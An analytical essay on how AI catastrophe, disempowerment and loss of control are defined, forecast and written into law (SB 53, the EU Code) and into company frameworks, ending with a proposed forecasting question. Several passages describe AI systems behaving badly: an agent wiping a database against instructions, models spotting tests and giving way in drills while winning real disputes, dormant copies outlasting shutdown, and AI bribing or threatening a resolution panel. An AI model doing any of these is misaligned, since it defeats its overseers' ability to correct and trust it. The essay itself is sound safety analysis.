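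In February 2026, people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100." Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

Their comments show that they interpreted the question differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on it. A third asked how much control most of us have over our time even today.

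It is also unclear whether "disempowerment" includes permanent rule by a human dictator with obedient AI, which falls outside the AI-steered world. The respondents took this danger seriously, since 43 of the 59 wanted the field to devote more of its resources to preventing people from using AI to seize power. The results don't show how many respondents included such a dictatorship in their 25%.

The sample is selective, since people who think AI is harmless rarely become leaders in AI safety. A commenter who works in the field also objected that the organizers had invited people partly for their views and then had them read memos by prominent members of the same circle. The organizers replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos.

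### Forecasts that count deaths

Forecasters can avoid some of these ambiguities by asking how many people will die. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts and others answered questions in May and June 2026 about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert's probabilities depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030:

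| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Two readers, one who saw the 2% and one who saw the 10%, might think experts disagreed, but the same people gave both figures under different assumptions.

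If progress is rapid, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The experts attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI, compared with 30% of the risk if progress is slow.

Ten percent of humanity is about 800 million people, so this threshold is far below extinction. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran in 2022, shows how much difference that makes. Its participants forecast both outcomes for AI, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive:

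| Outcome by 2100 | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Raising the number of deaths from a tenth of humanity to almost everyone cut the experts' probability to a quarter of what it had been, and the superforecasters' to less than a fifth. Nearly the same people answered both questions, so this is good evidence of how much changing the outcome alone can change the probabilities people state. The gap between the two groups hardly changed, and was a little wider for extinction.

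Some researchers set the threshold for catastrophe much lower. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a "catastrophic" outcome means something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a stock market crash or a large cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. The 272 experts in the study rated 24 risks and judged that 18 of them each had a more than 10% chance of such an outcome between 2025 and 2030. Because the threshold is so much lower, these estimates aren't directly comparable with the 0.08% and 1% above.

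The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his research on superforecasters, is involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), which uses AI models to forecast disasters that AI might cause. These range from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of 10% of the world's population. Tim Harford reported in the *Financial Times* in September 2026 that the models put the chance of AI killing 10% of the population at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%.

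Tetlock has long insisted that forecasters name a measurable event and a deadline, then wait for the outcome. Harford points out that waiting is not a satisfactory test when the event is human extinction. Smaller disasters can test the AIRO forecasters' accuracy before a larger one happens. However, a model that predicts cyberattacks accurately may still be wrong about takeover, which might not resemble any smaller disaster. The models may also have learned from human forecasts, so their agreement with the experts is weak confirmation.

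Forecasts based on death counts are clear, but they don't give the probability that AI will steer the world. A takeover that killed no one, or one that killed 400 million people, would not reach the 10% death threshold. A war in which human commanders used AI weapons could exceed it even though people remained in charge.

### Estimates from history

Another way to estimate the risk is to start from past events instead of opinions. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected "reference classes," meaning groups of events that the arrival of AI smarter than humans might resemble. They include newly intelligent species, governments and corporations, earlier inventions, and known threats of human extinction such as asteroids. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

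He used these groups to estimate the probabilities of two outcomes over roughly the next fifty years. His estimates for human extinction caused by AGI ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with an average of about 0.03–4% depending on how he combined the groups. His estimates for AGI controlling the resources now available to humans ranged from 5% to 60%, with an average of about 16–26%. Control therefore looks much more likely than extinction, as supporters of a definition based on control would expect.

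But the control figure is the expected share of resources that AI will control, not the probability of a takeover. An expected share of 20% could mean a 20% chance that AI controls everything, or it could mean that AI is certain to control a fifth of everything while people keep the rest. Only the first would give AI systems the power to steer the world.

Some of the evidence for this share has little to do with takeover. For example, Freitas-Groff includes government spending as a share of the economy and the share of work that machines could automate. Governments in many countries spend more than a third of national income, but people don't treat that share as the probability of a coup. His measure also includes AI that does what people want, and he notes that AI control could improve humanity's prospects.

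The extinction estimates have a different problem, which is that no human has ever observed a human extinction. For earlier inventions, Freitas-Groff starts with a standard statistical assumption that amounts to having already seen half an extinction and half a survival. After n threatening inventions that didn't wipe us out, the estimated risk from the next one is:

0.5 ÷ (n + 1)

The risk is 0.6% if we count 81 inventions that seemed threatening at the time, and about 6% if we count only seven. We can't tell from history which number to use, because someone has to decide which inventions seemed threatening.

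Freitas-Groff acknowledges these weaknesses. He calls the exercise rough, says he plays "a bit fast and loose" with the model, and recommends adjusting the results in light of other arguments. The exercise does show that a serious risk doesn't depend only on speculation about how AI systems will think. It also shows that the pessimists rely most on the comparison with what humans did to other large animals, many of which died out soon after people arrived. Extinction looks most likely if AI does the same to humans.

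### How much the wording explains

Many disagreements about P(doom) would shrink if people answered the same question. Greenblatt gives extinction a quarter of the probability of takeover. The experts' 2100 forecast was five times as high when they assumed rapid progress. Two people with the same beliefs could therefore state probabilities that differ by a factor of twenty, if one meant extinction under slow progress and the other meant takeover under rapid progress.

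Some gaps between forecasts are too large for differences in definition to explain. Samotsvety, a group of accomplished forecasters, put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, provided that no earlier catastrophe prevented it. If a quarter of those takeovers ended in extinction, the group's implied probability of extinction would be about 6%. The superforecasters in the tournament gave 0.38%. Most of that difference must come from what the two groups believe about AI.

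*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters. The participants spent eight weeks reading and arguing. By the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median skeptic put it at 0.12%. Everyone used the same definition, so its wording can't explain why the first estimate was more than 160 times the second.

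The definition covered only extinction and collapses that, for at least a million years, kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt objected that this included only about a quarter of the catastrophes he expected from AI takeover. He thought the economy would normally grow very fast under AI systems and that some people would survive. The researchers replied that they had first wanted something closer to Ord's definition but couldn't find a satisfactory way to judge whether a dystopia was permanent.

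The researchers also asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The worried group's median was 32%, and the skeptics' was 1%. The groups were much closer on whether AI would cause a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction at some point in the next thousand years. The worried group gave 40% and the skeptics 30%. This question had both a broader outcome and a later deadline, so we can't tell how much each change narrowed the gap.

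One question came close to the idea of an AI-steered world. Participants said when they expected AI to displace humans as the main force that determines what happens in the future. The median answer was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the skeptics. A typical member of either group might therefore call this displacement likely if there were no deadline, but their probabilities for displacement by 2100 would be far apart. The question covers displacement whether or not the AI systems pursue human interests, so it includes a happy future in which people choose to follow AI advice.

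Experts' backgrounds may also affect the probabilities they state. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, considers it effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) mentions both estimates and reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to basic concepts of AI safety. Rewording the question wouldn't make up for that lack of exposure, though learning the concepts wouldn't necessarily make everyone more worried.

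Rosenberg and colleagues identified four main sources of disagreement between their groups: how soon AI will far surpass people, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how well society will respond, and whether killing every human would remain difficult even for very advanced AI. Defining catastrophe by control makes the difficulty of killing everyone much less important, but people who agreed on that definition would still disagree about the other three.

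## Turning the definition into thresholds that can be checked

People can agree on what an AI-steered world is and still be unable to tell whether they live in one. Forecasters need an event that clearly either happens or doesn't by a certain date, companies need to know when to stop using a model, and courts need to know whether somebody broke the law. In practice they mostly use "loss of control", which is easier to observe than who steers the world but isn't the same thing.

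Safety engineers distinguish a hazard, a state that can lead to harm, from a loss, the harm itself. A nuclear reactor that nobody can shut down is hazardous even when nothing is leaking. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) reports that most writers treat loss of control over AI as a hazard, although one considers it a psychological harm in itself. A definition based on a hazard lets people raise the alarm before anyone gets hurt, but somebody has to judge what humans could still do. Officials can check a definition based on a loss by counting deaths and dollars, but only after the harm has occurred.

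### "No clear path to regaining control"

The main text of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts guided, defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible." The report's glossary keeps the 2025 edition's wording, "no clear path to regaining control," which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also uses.

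These two wordings can give different answers. Suppose AI agents have spread through a country's computers, and everyone knows that cutting off the electricity for a month would stop them. The path to regaining control is clear but extremely costly, so this is a loss of control under the main text's wording but not under the glossary's. If instead nobody knows how to stop the agents until a student finds a cheap way a week later, that week counts as a loss of control only under the glossary's wording, because there was no clear path but regaining control turned out to be neither impossible nor extremely costly.

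*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases an emergency plan on whether recovery is "extremely costly" or "impossible". If recovery is possible, governments can contain the AI systems by shutting down networks, data centers or, at worst, power stations, and then remove the threat. If it is impossible, it is too late for a plan. The same AI system could fall into either category, depending on whether people had kept a physical means of switching off the power, so testing the model alone can't determine which one applies. Gruetzemacher counts the permanent "complete marginalization of humanity" among the cases where recovery is impossible, so these cases need not end in extinction.

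Officials could easily be wrong about whether they have a way to regain control. They might announce that they had succeeded while dormant copies of the system remained on other devices, ready to restart when the power came back. Or they might have a way that works but never find out, because trying it would endanger millions of people who depend on the electricity grid.

Earlier warning signs are hard to judge too. The International AI Safety Report describes how difficult it is to set the level of capability at which a model is likely enough to undermine control that safeguards should be mandatory. Even if experts agreed on a level, evaluators might not notice when a model had passed it, because capabilities can combine in ways that nobody understands well.

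The report concentrates on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine people's efforts to control them. It mostly sets aside passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop exercising control. The Singapore Consensus includes both.

### Degrees of loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, tried to make the concept usable by asking how bad an event would be and how long it would last. The team, from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 described the outcome in enough detail for the team to estimate its cost. They sorted these events into three degrees:

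- Deviation: an AI system causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can easily contain it. None of the 12 scenarios was this mild.
- Bounded loss of control: the damage is great, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight scenarios were of this kind.
- Strict loss of control: the harm is as severe as possible and permanent. The other four scenarios were here, and all of them ended in human extinction.

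Deviation covers damage up to about $1.4 billion. Stix and colleagues got this figure by adjusting a 2011 threshold for inflation. A US government risk assessment from that year treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion.

The scale has two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. The researchers used economic cost as a stand-in for both and converted it into a score from 0 to 100:

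score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

A cost of $1 scores 0, $1.4 billion scores 62, and $550 trillion, the figure for extinction, scores 100. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios cost $30 billion, which scores 71.

Published scenarios rarely describe persistence in detail, so Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both axes. Each event therefore gets the same score for severity and persistence, and the graph shows only one measurement. They acknowledge that cost may not be a perfect proxy and invite others to find a better method.

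Extinction is at the extreme because it harms everyone as much as possible and leaves nobody to recover, and also because its losses are comparatively easy to calculate. The researchers based their upper boundary on existential catastrophe, which they describe as the point at which humanity absolutely loses control over its future, but they couldn't find a numerical measure of it in the literature. Their description seems to fit permanent disempowerment as well. However, they left human disempowerment out of the study because it was too uncertain.

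Suppose AI systems make everyone rich but decide everything important, and nobody can ever change this. If having no say is a harm, this outcome would have the maximum persistence. Its severity could be anywhere on the scale, because it affects everyone but people disagree about how badly. The graph uses economic cost, which would put the outcome at the bottom of both axes because nobody has lost any money. An AI agent that bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option would be in the same position.

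Stix and colleagues suggest that future researchers could measure severity by health or well-being instead, but an outcome in which people lose influence while staying healthy and happy would also score low. To register this outcome, the scale would have to measure permanence separately and treat the loss of influence as a harm.

### What the EU and California wrote

The European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may also do so in other ways. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since August 2, 2026.

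In the Code, loss of control means the risk that people will no longer be able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model." This definition describes a hazard and sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, nor does it require that control be hard to regain. Read literally, it covers failures that have already happened, such as a coding agent that wiped a company's database after people had told it not to change anything. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant this, because the Code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk," which must have a significant impact on the EU market. The Code leaves each company to set its own criteria for how much of this risk is acceptable.

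The words "a model" also matter. In a world that depends on thousands of AI models, people might be able to shut down any one of them, so that no single model is out of control, but still be unable to manage without the models as a whole.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, mostly describes losses. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, meaning one trained with a very large amount of computing power, will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do at least one of the following:

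- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

An analysis written for the California State Assembly gave an earlier draft's threshold as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Legislators could reasonably have chosen either 50 or 100 deaths, since neither number corresponds to a change in AI itself. State officials must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers, but they have no such duty for the casualty and damage thresholds.

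The law separately lists "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. One is a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. A single injured person is enough, but the law doesn't define "loss of control". Another is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. The Hugging Face break-in could qualify as the second kind even if nobody was hurt, provided the agents deceived OpenAI itself and their behavior showed such a risk.

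A bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 defines loss of control much more broadly. Its definition covers any AI system that operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended, which would seem to include a customer service chatbot that wrote a poem.

### What companies look for

Company safety frameworks mostly describe what a model can do or tends to do. Chin and colleagues summarize several of them. Meta's 2026 framework focuses on failures in Meta's ability to understand and oversee its systems. The warning signs include a model that can do AI research by itself, can detect testing or monitoring, and changes its behavior in response. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework covers models that could undermine human control. Also in 2025, xAI made loss of control one of its two main risk categories and measured tendencies such as deception and sycophancy.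 Under its 2024 framework, the South Korean company NAVER reviews a model's capabilities whenever its performance improves greatly.

*Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy for an imaginary developer published by the evaluation group METR, repeats the EU's definition. A company that adopted the policy would still have to decide which test results meant that people could no longer reliably direct a model.

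The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) has a scale of warning levels for AI systems. At Level 5, control mechanisms have fundamentally broken down, corrective measures don't work, and there is large-scale harm with few ways to contain it. The institute expects control to be lost gradually. In an interview about the report, it describes loss of control as the point when a human operator can no longer prevent or limit undesired outcomes.

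These measures are useful to a company because it can test its own model but not the world economy. However, they don't show how much influence people still have. A model could pass every test for deception while its customers replaced all their managers with it.

Stix and colleagues propose checking what people allow AI systems to do, since researchers don't agree on which capabilities or tendencies would lead to a loss of control. An inspector can find out whether a system is connected to a power grid, which tools it has, and whether it needs a person's approval before it acts. This is much easier than finding out what the system would do if it had the chance. Stix and colleagues also warn of a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control, and it would only take something going wrong for that to happen. Asking whether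 we are in this state is close to asking our question of who would win a dispute, and inspectors could check it before the dispute happened.

### Slow losses of influence

Suppose a government replaces its officials with AI systems over twenty years. Each replacement is legal, saves money and injures nobody. By the end, no one in the government understands the budget or could run the country without the systems, but California's threshold has not been met because there has never been an incident to report. A thousand separate accidents that killed 40 people each would not meet it either, despite a total of 40,000 deaths.

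| Definition | Harm required | How hard it must be to regain control | Slow, passive losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, main text | None stated | Extremely costly or impossible | Mostly set aside |
| Singapore Consensus | None stated | No clear path | Included |
| EU Code of Practice | No fixed amount, but a significant impact on the EU market | No requirement | Not mentioned |
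| SB 53, catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | No requirement | Missed unless they lead to such an incident |
| Stix and colleagues, strict loss of control | The greatest possible | Impossible | Disempowerment left out |

The EU Code mentions concentration of power and risks to democratic processes as examples for companies to draw on when they look for risks beyond the four that every company following the Code has to assess.

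Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem," because it may be hard to say when it happened. To detect such a change, someone would have to measure the same things every year, such as how often officials reverse an AI system's decisions, how often the reversal takes effect, and how long a ministry or an army could function with its AI systems switched off. A steady decline in these measures would be a warning even if no single year looked alarming.

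### A forecasting question

Here is one way to turn the definition of an AI-steered world into a question with a deadline:

**Will the world be AI-steered for at least one full calendar year before January 1, 2051?**

The answer is yes if all four indicators hold throughout the same year. The first two apply to three areas: armed force, the development of new AI systems, and the use of land and energy.

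| Part of the definition | Indicator |
|---|---|
| AI systems usually get their way | In at least two of the three areas, most government attempts to reverse an AI system's decision fail, in countries that together produce over half of the world's output. |
| Nobody can rely on them to protect people | Independent testers find that the systems in those areas sacrifice people's safety or informed wishes to other aims, or the testers can't get enough access to check. |
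| People are unlikely to regain control | Fifty forecasters, working separately, give a median probability below 10% that people will regain control within a century. |
| People didn't knowingly choose this | The people of those countries haven't voted to accept the arrangement after hearing that they would lose control and might never regain it. |

Governments that depend on AI systems may rarely try to overrule them, which would leave nothing to count for the first indicator. Each year, they would therefore also reverse 20 randomly chosen AI decisions as a drill and check whether the systems complied.

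A panel of nine people from at least six countries would resolve the question. The organizers would name the panelists and their deputies in advance. The panel would question witnesses in person and inspect some sites without help from AI. Either answer would need six votes. If neither got six, the panel would declare the question void, publish the votes and leave the forecasts unscored.

The panel would also need rules for disputed cases:

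- An organization counts as an AI system if human minds no longer do a significant part of its thinking.
- If a human ruler could still stop the AI systems, the answer is no, however badly the ruler behaves.
- If people withhold the records for an indicator, the panel decides from whatever other evidence it has. If AI systems withhold them against a government's orders, the indicator counts as met.

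Many of these numbers are arbitrary, like those in California's law. Setting them in advance is meant to stop people from choosing them after they know what happened.

### How the question could resolve wrongly

The panel could answer yes even when people had got what they wanted. Suppose governments agree in 2040 to ban nuclear weapons and unlicensed superintelligence, and build AI systems to enforce the ban. They make the systems impossible to override so that no later government can cheat. Some governments try anyway and fail. The systems keep testers out because anyone who inspected them might learn how to disable them. Forecasters see little chance that the arrangement will change. Parliaments approved the treaty, but there was no public vote. All four indicators hold, even though the systems reliably do what most people want.

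The panel could also answer no in a world that AI systems were steering. According to the International AI Safety Report, models now regularly recognize when evaluators are testing them. AI systems that recognized the drills could give way in every one and still win the disputes that mattered. Or they could persuade officials so effectively that no disputes arose. The first indicator would then fail, and the panel would report that people were in charge.

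These errors change the probability that a forecaster should state. Suppose the chance of an AI-steered world by the deadline is 20%. The panel would recognize such a world 60% of the time, and would wrongly report one 5% of the time when it didn't exist. If we ignore void results, the chance of a yes is:

(20% × 60%) + (80% × 5%) = 16%

A forecaster who believed the true chance was 20% should answer 16% to get a good score. If AI systems hid their power so well that the panel recognized it only 10% of the time, the chance of a yes would fall to 6%, and two-thirds of yes answers would be wrong.

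The panel also might not be free to answer. Its members might be dead or in hiding after a violent takeover. After a peaceful one, AI systems could bribe or threaten them, or forge the evidence they relied on. A "no" would therefore be very weak evidence, because AI systems that ran the world could make sure the panel gave that answer. A "yes" would be more believable. The panel's ability to publish it wouldn't prove that humans were still in control, because AI systems with secure power might not care what the panel said.

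Paying forecasters is an easier problem. Someone who expects a yes could take the money now and repay it with interest if the answer is no, but this wouldn't help anyone find out which answer was right.

Questions with earlier deadlines would avoid much of the difficulty, because people would still be free to investigate when the questions came due. One such question is whether, before 2029, an AI company will try to shut down one of its own systems and fail for seven days. A "yes" would be a good reason to raise the estimate for the longer-term question, though it wouldn't show that AI systems steered the world. AIRO similarly tests its forecasts on smaller disasters.

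Even this question may be hard to resolve from public information. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days of discovering them, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the state will publish a yearly summary that combines the incidents and leaves out names. Readers might learn that a company had lost control of a model, but not how long the model kept running. Whoever resolves the question would therefore need access to the original reports.
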